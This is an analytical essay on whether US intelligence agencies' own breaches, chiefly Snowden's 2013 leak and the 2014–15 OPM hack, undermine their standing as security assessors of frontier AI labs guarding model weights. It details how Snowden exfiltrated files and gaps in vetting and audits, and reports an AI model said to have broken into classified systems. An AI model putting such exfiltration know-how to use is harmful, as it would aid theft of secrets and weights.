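# Whether intelligence agencies' own breaches undermine their credibility as security assessors

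## Why agencies are proposed as judges of AI lab security, and what the objection says

Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies are increasingly involved in overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States the main one is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's secret networks. One proposal would make such agencies security assessors of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The agencies would examine each lab's defences and judge whether it could stop a hostile state from stealing its models. Supporters argue that nobody else knows enough about how states steal secrets to do this job.

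Critics answer by citing five serious breaches of the agencies or the governments they serve: Edward Snowden's removal of NSA documents in 2013, the theft of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2014 and 2015, the release of NSA hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, the CIA's loss of its own tools in the Vault 7 leak, and the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020. Whether these breaches disqualify an agency as an assessor depends a good deal on what it would do in that role.

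### What a lab has to keep from a state

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI lab is the file containing a model's weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the research or the computing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for government involvement in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He adds a second asset, "algorithmic secrets", meaning the methods a lab uses to train better models. These are harder to protect because, he writes, many of them could be explained in a short conversation, and thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ones.

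The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to US national security work. In a 2024 report RAND's researchers set out five security levels and defined each by the attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders (people with authorised access who steal, leak or sabotage).
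- Level 4: the routine operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5, or SL5: the same states when the theft is a top priority.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises the same report but places both companies below level 3. On Faisal's more favourable account, the two labs can keep out criminal gangs but not, reliably, skilled hackers working for a government.

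Because the levels describe attackers, certifying a lab at level 5 requires a fairly good idea of what a first-rate intelligence service does when it badly wants something. Victims and security firms publish a great deal about criminal attacks, but state operations come to light late or never. The case for using intelligence agencies as assessors starts from this gap in public knowledge.

### The case for the agencies

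Aschenbrenner thinks private companies will lose to state hackers, who have already hacked iPhones using only a phone number, broken into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers were not connected to the internet, and slipped malicious code into software updates used by big technology companies and the US government. He points out that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft. He also reports an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if that were its first priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.

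He admits that the government does not have "a perfect track record" on security, but thinks that it alone has the "infrastructure, know-how, and competencies" to protect secrets of national-defence grade. His examples are the authority to vet employees intensively and to threaten leakers with prison, physical security for data centres, and the experience of the NSA and of "the people behind the security clearances". He expects a lab to need measures including data centres with no outside connection, research staff who work only in rooms built for handling secret material (SCIFs), and constant penetration testing "by the NSA or similar", in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

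The powers to vet and jail people are reasons for the government to *protect* a lab's secrets, perhaps by running the project itself, but they have little bearing on whether government inspectors would judge somebody else's defences well. An assessor needs know-how, and Aschenbrenner offers less evidence of that. He cites the unnamed expert and says that private companies lack expertise on state attacks. His list of state feats also supports his case, though he doesn't explain how. The best-known attack on an isolated nuclear programme used the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and most accounts credit it to the United States and Israel. People who can do that know things about isolated networks that an ordinary auditor wouldn't know.

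But he thinks government becomes indispensable only towards the top of RAND's scale. He notes that quantitative trading firms mostly keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. In his view, labs that copied such firms would be much better protected against ordinary economic espionage, without an agency's involvement.

Others have made the know-how argument since, usually about testing AI models. Defense One (2026) reported in May that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a report for the news site Axios (VandeHei, 2026), describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, which means attacking them with permission to find weaknesses.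 That claim compares the NSA only with other federal agencies, not with private firms. Probing a model also takes somewhat different skills from breaking into the building that houses it.

The labs' own hiring is perhaps better evidence, because it suggests they think the agencies' knowledge is worth paying for. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have been recruiting from US intelligence to defend themselves against foreign spies. But the hiring weakens the "only" in Aschenbrenner's argument, since former officers can take much of what they know to a private employer, and could take it to a private assessor too. They cannot take the agencies' legal powers or current intelligence about what foreign services are planning.

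### The objection

The objection is that agencies that could not protect their own secrets should not certify how well others protect theirs. It is stronger as an argument about standards than as a charge of hypocrisy, because an agency with breaches of its own could still judge a lab's security correctly. The NSA and the CIA were using most of the measures on Aschenbrenner's list, including clearances, secure rooms, closed networks and the threat of prison, long before the leaks, and the secrets still got out. A lab that adopted the same measures on an agency's advice might pass the agency's inspection and then fail in the same way. If so, the breaches count against the agencies' standard for adequate security, which a lab relies on when it accepts their verdict.

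Another worry is that an assessment's findings could be stolen. A thorough inspector ends up with a list of ways into the lab, including some that the lab has not yet closed. A thief who stole the list could skip much of the planning for a break-in. An agency that has lost its own hacking tools has to explain why it would keep this list safer.

Outsiders also cannot easily check an agency's verdicts. Agencies usually keep their defensive successes secret, along with their reasons for judging one system secure and another insecure. The public hears disproportionately about failures, which critics treat as grounds for distrust and supporters can treat as an unrepresentative sample.

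Aschenbrenner cites the theft of 22 million clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) as evidence that state attackers are formidable. To a critic, it would show that the US government guards its data poorly. Both can be true. But the theft is awkward for Aschenbrenner in particular, because he counts the people behind the clearance system among the government's strengths, and the attackers took that system's files.

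Breaches reported in the autumn of 2026 gave critics new examples. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times story of 24 November published in the Straits Times, reported that intruders had entered a system that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies used to analyse public information. The intruders apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year. President Donald Trump had just appeared to confirm a hack of the FBI's national crime database, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the bureau was dealing with it "in the ordinary course". According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), the New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers linked to China had most likely broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and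 the Agriculture Department.

These cases are embarrassing, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because they show something about the government's routine security but little about how it protects its most sensitive information. The spy agencies' system held unclassified material, people familiar with the breach said no classified material was at risk, and neither report names the NSA among the victims. Senator Mark Warner made a more serious claim in June, when he said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into "almost all" classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* adds that no agency has publicly confirmed this.

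### Who sets which government standard

More than one body sets security standards for the US government, and the standards differ. US law separates national security systems, roughly those that handle classified information or serve intelligence and military operations, from ordinary civilian systems.

The Committee on National Security Systems, whose members come from many departments, sets policy for national security systems, and the NSA supplies much of the technical content. The NSA's director is also National Manager for these systems, one of four posts that come with the job, according to General Joshua Rudd's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation. Another of the four is command of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, so the person who oversees the defence of secret networks also directs attacks on other countries' networks.

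The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the standards and guidelines for civilian systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues directives that civilian agencies must follow. Trump kept this division in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June. He told the committee to prioritize defending national security systems and CISA to issue new directives for civilian ones.

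A private lab's own research network normally falls under neither set of rules. Government standards apply where a lab sells to the government. OpenAI, for instance, offers its models to federal customers through a service that has passed FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud products for federal use, but that approval covers the service, not the whole company. The standard people use for securing model weights comes from RAND, a research institute, and no law requires a lab to meet any of its levels.

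OPM was a civilian office, and the NSA did not run its network, so the breach there does not necessarily show a failure of the standards the NSA would bring to a lab.

### The NSA's position in December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a large role in assessing AI models but almost none in the labs' own security. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a right to be consulted.

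In outline, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Although Trump named protecting American intellectual property from theft as an aim of the policy, the order does not provide for lab inspections, so a developer could submit a model, have it designated as covered and release it without any official having looked at the servers that hold its weights.

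A companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, issued on 5 June, is the nearest thing in current policy to an NSA role in assessing labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the memorandum has the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. This amounts to cooperation, since the briefing mentions no pass mark or power to fail anyone.

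The agency itself has mostly been interested in the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. "Access" might mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies had agreed or make clear whether the voluntary programme was fully running.

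VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, which he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He names no models or officials, so the claim is hard to assess, but it is not far-fetched, because the Congressional Research Service had already noted in July that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. If he is right, the government is using informal pressure to get what the order does not authorise it to require.

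At almost the same time, Reuters reported on a narrower matter, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people said that, at the NSA's request, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on breaking encryption. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

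The proposals concern cryptography research, not lab security in general, but they bear on the dispute. VandeHei wrote that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the labs' code-breaking work, and he added that the labs "secure and police themselves". Clearances would extend part of the government's security system to the labs, and attackers have already taken that system's files from OPM. A first look would give copies, or at least summaries, of very dangerous findings to an agency that has lost dangerous material before.

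The public may also see less of the official testing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) discusses reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and since renamed CAISSI, had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, outsiders have lost one way to compare an agency's private verdict with a published one.

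### Four jobs that people call "assessment"

Much of the argument conflates four jobs that require different abilities. Each of the five breaches has to be assessed against all four, because a breach may be evidence that an agency is unfit for one job but not another.

A standard-setter writes the requirements. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Good standards depend on knowing which attacks are coming. A standard-setter can anticipate them correctly even if its own staff or another department fails to follow the advice.

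A tester attacks the defences with permission. The NSA has been doing this with Anthropic's Mythos, which current and former officials described to the New York Times as a tool for testing the defences of US military networks. A tester needs to be skilled at attack, and an agency's loss of documents to an insider is little evidence of whether it has that skill.

A judge decides whether the defences suffice. In government, this usually means accreditation, in which an official signs a statement that a system meets its requirements and may operate. The judge has to weigh what the testers found and what they probably missed against the drawbacks of delay. An agency that repeatedly declared its own networks sound shortly before losing data from them would be less credible as a judge, and for a lab this may be the most telling kind of failure.

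A custodian holds the secrets that the assessment produces. If testers report an unguarded route to a lab's weights, whoever stores that report is a custodian until the lab closes the route, and for some time afterwards. Discussing Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details and threat data gathered in federal systems could become a target. The order does attach confidentiality and insider-risk conditions to the models that developers hand over. A breach bears more directly on this job than on the other three, because a custodian's only task is to keep things secret.

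## The Snowden disclosures of 2013: an insider at the NSA

Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run the NSA's computers, copied a very large number of classified documents from its networks in 2012 and 2013, then gave many of them to journalists. How he did it matters more here than whether he was right to expose the surveillance programmes the documents described, which people still argue about, because someone stealing model weights for a foreign state could start with the same kind of access.

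The fullest public account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which took two years. The committee did not interview Snowden, and for his co-workers' accounts it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the review dishonest, according to International Business Times UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. The Century Foundation, a think tank, published a critique calling the committee's summary one-sided. Wizner objected mainly to the claims about Snowden's character and the harm he did. There is less reason to doubt the review's description of how the files got out, because it rests largely on the NSA's own documents and embarrasses the agency.

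### What the vetting missed

Snowden had worked for the CIA as a junior technician, where supervisors repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. When a contractor put him forward for NSA work in 2009, the NSA checked a clearance database that the intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him and gave him access. An entry about him was added soon afterwards, but the NSA never learned of it because it had already done its check and the database did not send an alert. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry, but he kept his NSA access.

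A company working for OPM finished Snowden's periodic reinvestigation in May 2011 without trying to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. It obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. In 2012 he took a polygraph that was inconclusive, then passed on the second attempt.

### How the documents got out

Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 as a systems administrator, someone with extra rights on a network so that he can maintain it. The committee found that none of his methods for gathering files needed advanced computer skills. They went roughly as follows:

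1. **Bulk downloading.** On 12 July 2012 he began using wget and DownThemAll, two ordinary programs for downloading many files at once. The NSA kept both on its classified networks for administrators. He fed them lists of page addresses, sometimes with a short script that counted through numbered pages.
2. **Other people's files.** He used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives. He also asked several colleagues for their security credentials, which gave him files that his own account could not open. One of them later lost their clearance and resigned.
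3. **Storage.** He saved what he found on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed how full it was and asked why, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA's alarms for abnormal traffic did not go off, because moving large amounts of data between servers was part of his work.
4. **Removal.** In late August 2012 he requested a "thin-on-thick" computer, a full desktop machine that only displayed a virtual desktop running on a server. NSA Hawaii used these to avoid buying new equipment, so he needed no special approval. The NSA logged what people did on its ordinary desktops, but the hybrid left a gap, whose details remain secret, and he used it to get files onto removable media.

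In March 2013 Snowden took a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at the NSA centre that helps defend military networks against foreign hackers. The job gave him access to more documents but not to the thin-on-thick machine he needed to copy them, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to use one there. He had no work reason to be in that office, and comparing door records with job assignments might have revealed this.

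In mid-May Snowden asked for two weeks' medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first story appeared.

The committee named three fairly simple controls that would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have set its systems to detect misuse of tools like wget, disabled removable media on the computers of staff who didn't need it, and required a second person for any transfer to removable media. The agency had also had a warning in 2010, when the army analyst Chelsea Manning gave military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. The national security lawyer Carrie Cordero (2017), in *What the WikiLeaks CIA Dump Says*, dates the era of mass digital leaks by insiders to that year. The intelligence agencies then changed their procedures to put more weight on safeguarding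 information, but Snowden started downloading files two years after Manning's leak.

### Why nobody could say exactly what he took

The published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count different things:

- **Shared with reporters:** between 50,000 and 200,000 documents, according to General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, in autumn 2013.
- **Touched, and possibly downloaded:** more than a million, Alexander said in 2014, adding that the agency had no accurate way of counting what Snowden actually took with him.
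- **Removed from the networks:** about 1.5 million, according to both the House committee and the Department of Defense Inspector General. The committee's figure leaves out 374,000 blank documents.
- **Published or referred to in the press by August 2016:** less than a tenth of 1% of the 1.5 million, so under 1,500.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had handled some of the files, was harsher in 2015. He wrote in *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents*, on Schneier on Security, that the NSA had so few controls that it could only guess at the loss by extrapolating from newspaper reports. That seems too strong, at least for the later estimates. NSA investigators reconstructed much of Snowden's method from forensic evidence, and nobody could have identified 374,000 blank files from press reports. But the investigators still could not establish who had ended up with which documents.

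This made the loss harder to repair. The Defense Department assumed the worst and reviewed all 1.5 million documents, while the intelligence agencies assessed only the small subset that had appeared in the media. The committee complained that the agencies had no plan to assess most of the rest.

Schneier also doubted that Snowden was the first to exploit such weak controls, and thought Russia and China had probably taken the same files earlier by hacking. He offers no direct evidence, only examples of intrusions into unclassified government networks and a worry that an unnamed intelligence official shared with him. But the NSA identified Snowden only after he had left, and he then named himself in public, which a spy would have had strong reason not to do.

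Britain lost secrets too. Snowden never worked for GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but the NSA and GCHQ share a great deal, and he could reach British material through the NSA. In August 2013 a senior British official told the High Court that files seized from David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents. GCHQ's controls could not have prevented the loss once the material was on an ally's network.

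### The repair

The NSA began a programme called "Secure the Net" in June 2013, which grew to 40 measures. Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also began monitoring staff for unusual behaviour and running independent audits to catch breaches of the rules.

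These changes were sensible and close to what would have stopped Snowden. But Neuberger, who had helped to run them, was describing their design. The Department of Defense Inspector General, whose office is outside the NSA, audited how far the agency had carried them out. The government declassified the audit the following year, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported.

The auditors worked from January to July 2016, after Congress asked for the review. They picked seven of the 40 measures that they thought posed a higher risk and visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. Their sample was not random, so the results do not give a failure rate for the whole agency. Besides reading policies and interviewing staff, they tried to get into the server racks and tested whether the login controls kept people out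 of systems they had no approval to use.

| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model for administrators' access | Effective | Tiers of access tied to assigned tasks |
| Count administrators and remove rights they don't need | Effective | The NSA had sorted administrators into the new tiers |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
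| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Did not cover all high-risk users |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Did not cover everyone with special access |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | Numbers kept rising |
| Fewer people allowed to move data with removable media | Not effective | Numbers kept rising |

The last two rows are the most worrying because the NSA had reported both reductions as complete. Before the leaks, it did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials told the auditors they had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In 2013 the agency removed some users' rights, made them reapply, and treated the resulting count as a reduction when it should have been the baseline for measuring one.

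The list of people allowed to transfer data with removable media had become corrupted in the months before the reforms. The NSA therefore guessed at the old number, asked everyone to reapply in early 2014, and declared the reduction complete when it received fewer requests than it had guessed. Approvals then rose over the next 12 months. An NSA official said the real aim had been to overhaul how the agency vetted these people. That may be true, and the vetting may have improved, but the measure was supposed to cut their number.

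The auditors blamed the lack of a proper plan. The NSA's deputy chief information officer repeatedly told them that the agency had been more concerned with acting than with first assessing specific risks, and the NSA did not complete a risk assessment until April 2016. The agency asked the auditors to soften that passage, saying it had acted out of urgency, but they declined. In its formal reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and wrote that it had layered its defences because no single tactic could remove the danger.

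The House committee also tracked these repairs. In July 2014, a year after the first story, many measures were unfinished, including the two-stage controls for administrators. By August 2016, four of the 40 were still outstanding. That figure may understate the remaining work, because it came from the NSA's own list, and the auditors had found items marked complete on such lists when the work was only partly done.

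### The record after 2016

Later evidence is thinner because the public mostly sees unclassified summaries. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general began publishing these twice a year. The first listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among the rules staff were not applying properly. The Defense Department's auditors had raised the same problem about two years earlier.

Regular audits under the federal information security law also rate each area of the NSA's security from level 1, where practice is ad hoc, to level 5. Federal guidance generally counts level 4 as effective. MeriTalk reported that in the 2018 audit no area at the NSA scored above level 3, and contingency planning was at level 1. The area closest to Snowden's methods, identity and access management, covers who can log in and what they can then do, and it was one of two areas that reached level 3. The 2016 auditors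 used a different test, so the two audits can't show whether the NSA's security improved or worsened.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), released in unclassified form on 29 May, continues the series. Such reports are a point in the agency's favor, because outsiders can learn more from them about the NSA's security failings than most private companies would reveal about theirs, although the most useful details usually stay classified.

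### Could anyone have stopped a determined insider?

Defenders of the agency reply that a determined enough insider will get past almost any organisation's security. Both sets of investigators accepted part of this argument. The House committee wrote that nobody could reduce the risk to zero, and the Defense Department's auditors agreed with the NSA that the agency could not eliminate insider threats.

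Snowden's position as an insider is a weak excuse for the 2013 breach. He used standard download tools and a computer he could request without special approval, and the controls he would have struggled to beat were cheap. The excuse is even weaker for 2016, when the NSA knew how he had done it but still had unlocked server racks and a growing number of people authorized to move data with removable media. Two other NSA workers, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, were taking classified material home while the agency was tightening its security.

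The NSA was not unusual in this. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined insider-threat programmes at six parts of the Defense Department and found that only three had established a baseline of normal activity. Without one, monitoring software has trouble distinguishing theft from a busy administrator's normal work, which is roughly why Snowden's transfers raised no alarm.

In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman who did computer support for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had posted classified documents to a chat group on Discord, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The security failures were ordinary ones, as they had been in Snowden's case a decade earlier. Teixeira's superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he had no need to see and told him to stop, but several did not report all they knew. Air Force investigators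 also found that the unit had no permission controls on printing.

A 2025 case supports the defenders better. In May of that year, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied secrets by hand onto notepaper at his desk, intending to give them to a foreign government. Software that tracks downloads would not detect handwritten copying, and a person who works on catching insiders knows what such software monitors.

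For an AI lab, this means the reply is stronger for some secrets than for others. Files of model weights can run to terabytes, far too much to write down by hand, so a thief has to move them through a machine, where limits on copying and a second person's approval can work. A thief could write down training methods by hand, so to protect those the lab would depend on vetting, which failed at almost every step in Snowden's case.

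### What this means for the four jobs

The NSA's record on setting standards is better than its reputation might suggest. Many of the measures it wrote down after the leaks would have stopped Snowden, and AI labs could adopt them fairly easily. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. A lab could therefore apply the strictest rules to a small group. The Snowden case is stronger evidence against standards that rely on clearances and polygraphs, since he had passed both.

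The theft has little bearing on the NSA's skill as a tester. Schneier on Security cites other top-secret NSA documents as evidence that by 2008 the agency's hackers could take data from well-secured computers with no internet connection.

The audits damage the NSA's credibility as a security assessor more than the theft does, because they showed that the agency told Congress work was complete when some of it wasn't. However, the NSA was assessing its own work, and it has less reason to be generous to a lab. The auditors who caught the problem were also government officials, but their office did not run the networks, and they checked the server racks in person. The audits are therefore a stronger argument against self-certification, by agencies or labs, than against government assessors. Still, an agency that accepted "we took action" as proof that its own work was complete might accept the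 same from a lab.

The disclosures most damage the NSA's credibility as a custodian of sensitive information. As an administrator in Hawaii, Snowden was able to collect documents from two networks, the NSA's internal one and another that serves the whole intelligence community. A report on a lab's weaknesses would need much tighter access controls, including a second person's approval for any copy. Before handing over such a report, a lab could reasonably ask how many people would have the rights to open it, a question the NSA would have struggled to answer in June 2013 because it did not know how many privileged users it had.

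## The OPM breach of 2014 and 2015: security-clearance files in a civilian office

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human-resources office, so critics who list its breach beside the NSA's have to explain why it counts against intelligence agencies. Their best answer is that OPM held the background investigations of people cleared for secret work across much of the government. Intelligence agencies presumably understood what a foreign service could do with those files, yet OPM spent very little on protecting them. Its cybersecurity spending in 2015 was about $7 million, the lowest of the 24 federal bodies listed in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff.

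### Two intruders and one expulsion

Hackers were on OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), but investigators worked this out only in 2015, from old malware. OPM first learned of an intrusion in March 2014. Dark Reading reported that US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, had passed on a third party's warning that data was leaving the network.

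OPM watched this intruder for about two months before acting. In that time the intruder copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held background investigations. A witness told the committee that some of these documents may have contained account names, machine names and network addresses for those systems.

The House investigators called this intruder Hacker X1. On 7 May 2014 someone they called Hacker X2 logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, then installed malware and created a back door. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that OPM saw X1 getting close to the background files and worked with the Department of Homeland Security to plan an expulsion it called the "Big Bang". OPM removed X1 on 27 May, but nobody had noticed X2, who stayed and took nearly all the important data.

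| When | What the intruders took | Where it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2014 | Manuals and system documents | OPM's network |
| July and August 2014 | Background investigations | OPM's network |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | An Interior Department data centre that stored them for OPM |
| About 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | Part of the background-investigation data |

In July 2014, in response to press reports, OPM admitted losing some material but said it included no personal information. X2 began copying the background files at about the same time.

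The committee's staff concluded that the two attacks were probably connected and possibly coordinated. The staff linked the attacks to Axiom and Deep Panda, two groups that security researchers associate with the Chinese state. Officials would not name a country in open session when Congress questioned them in June 2015.

### What the files were worth

OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* gives the official counts:

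- **Personnel records:** 4.2 million current and former federal employees.
- **Background investigations:** 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for an investigation. The other 1.8 million were mostly their spouses or partners.
- **Fingerprints:** about 5.6 million people, all of them also among the 21.5 million.

The House committee used the same figures for personnel records and background investigations. Most people in the personnel records also appear in the background files, so the two thefts together affected about 22.1 million people. The "22 million" that Aschenbrenner and others cite comes from this total, which counts people, not clearance files. About 600,000 of them lost only personnel records, and OPM also investigated applicants for jobs that needed no clearance.

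*Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (2015) reports that the fingerprint figure rose in September 2015, when OPM and the Defense Department found archived records that nobody had analysed. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the committee's view that the country will never know for certain which documents the attackers took, because OPM logged too little. The NSA also had trouble determining which documents Snowden took.

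Applicants for a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, which ran to 127 pages online. They list relatives, friends, foreign contacts, old addresses, debts, arrests and some medical history, and investigators add notes from interviews. At a hearing on 16 June 2015, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Representative Gerry Connolly pointed out that these notes can include unconfirmed rumours. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to find people it might blackmail or recruit. Another member, Ron DeSantis, noted that the forms would give China a list of its own citizens who were close to American officials.

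Spies working under cover may have been exposed even if OPM held no file on them. PBS reported fears that an officer posing as an ordinary government employee would be missing from the personnel records or have a record with suspicious gaps. The stolen fingerprints add to the risk because an officer who changes names still has the same fingerprints. OPM offered victims credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, which are reasonable protection against fraud but do little against an intelligence service. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has called the data a lasting "treasure trove".

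### Who found the malware

OPM discovered X2's intrusion on 15 or 16 April 2015. Brendan Saulsbury, an engineer from the contractor SRA who worked in OPM's security operations centre, found malware on two servers sending signals to an outside address. Someone had registered the address, opmsecurity.org, under the name Steve Rogers, who is Captain America in the comics. The malware was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM didn't use, so Saulsbury was immediately certain that it was malicious. A tool from another company, Cylance, identified the malware, and Cylance then helped OPM quarantine it.

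A third company, CyTech, also claimed the discovery. It had scanned OPM's servers during a product demonstration on 21 April, and in June the Wall Street Journal reported that the demonstration had uncovered the breach. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the claim in a May 2016 letter. He cited US-CERT's reports and an internal email from 17 April that credited Cylance's tool. He wrote that CyTech had found the same malware, but five or six days later.

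The Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, declined to sign the letter. His staff's report still gave CyTech some part in the detection, according to Biometric Update, and he asked Congress's audit office whether OPM had broken spending law by using the company's software without paying. OPM replied that it had run a trial version and received no bill. Cummings has the better evidence on who detected the breach first, since the email predates the demonstration. But OPM had wiped CyTech's device before returning it in August 2015, while Congress was investigating, which made its account harder to check.

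EINSTEIN, the system Homeland Security uses to screen internet traffic at civilian agencies, did not detect the intrusion on OPM's own network. After OPM supplied details of the malware, officials used EINSTEIN to search older traffic and found the theft from the Interior Department's data centre, according to Ozment's Senate testimony, *The OPM Compromise and the DHS Role in Federal Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service (2015) wrote that summer that EINSTEIN had partly detected the breach, which is fair for the personnel records but not for the background files.

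Private firms therefore did much of the work of discovering the breach. They also contributed to it, because X2 got in with a contractor's credentials. Hackers had penetrated both KeyPoint itself and USIS, the company that carried out Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation, in 2014. The committee's Democrats stressed this in their response to the Republican report and said that some of the records had come from contractors, not from OPM.

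### The inspector general's warnings

OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007. In *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), the inspector general's head of audits testified that OPM at first lacked basic security policies and later lacked a central team to enforce them. Each part of OPM managed its own computers, and the staff responsible for security often had no security training and held another full-time job.

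The 2014 audit contained 29 recommendations. Some of OPM's vulnerability scans didn't work, and the agency left some servers unscanned because it had no accurate list of its servers. None of its 47 major applications required a smart card to log in, although the White House budget office had told agencies to require one by the start of the 2012 fiscal year.

Eleven of the 47 systems were running without a valid authorization, the federal term for accreditation. Two were support systems that more than 65% of OPM's own systems depended on, and two others belonged to the office that ran background investigations. In November 2014 the inspector general recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorization, but she shut down none of them.

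Archuleta told Congress that OPM also had to pay retirees and keep other services running, and that the intruders were already inside when the advice came. Her chief information officer, Donna Seymour, called an authorization "merely the documentation" of a system's controls. Both had a point. X2 had finished copying the background files by the end of August, so a shutdown in November would have been too late to protect them. It might have protected the fingerprints, which were stolen the following March.

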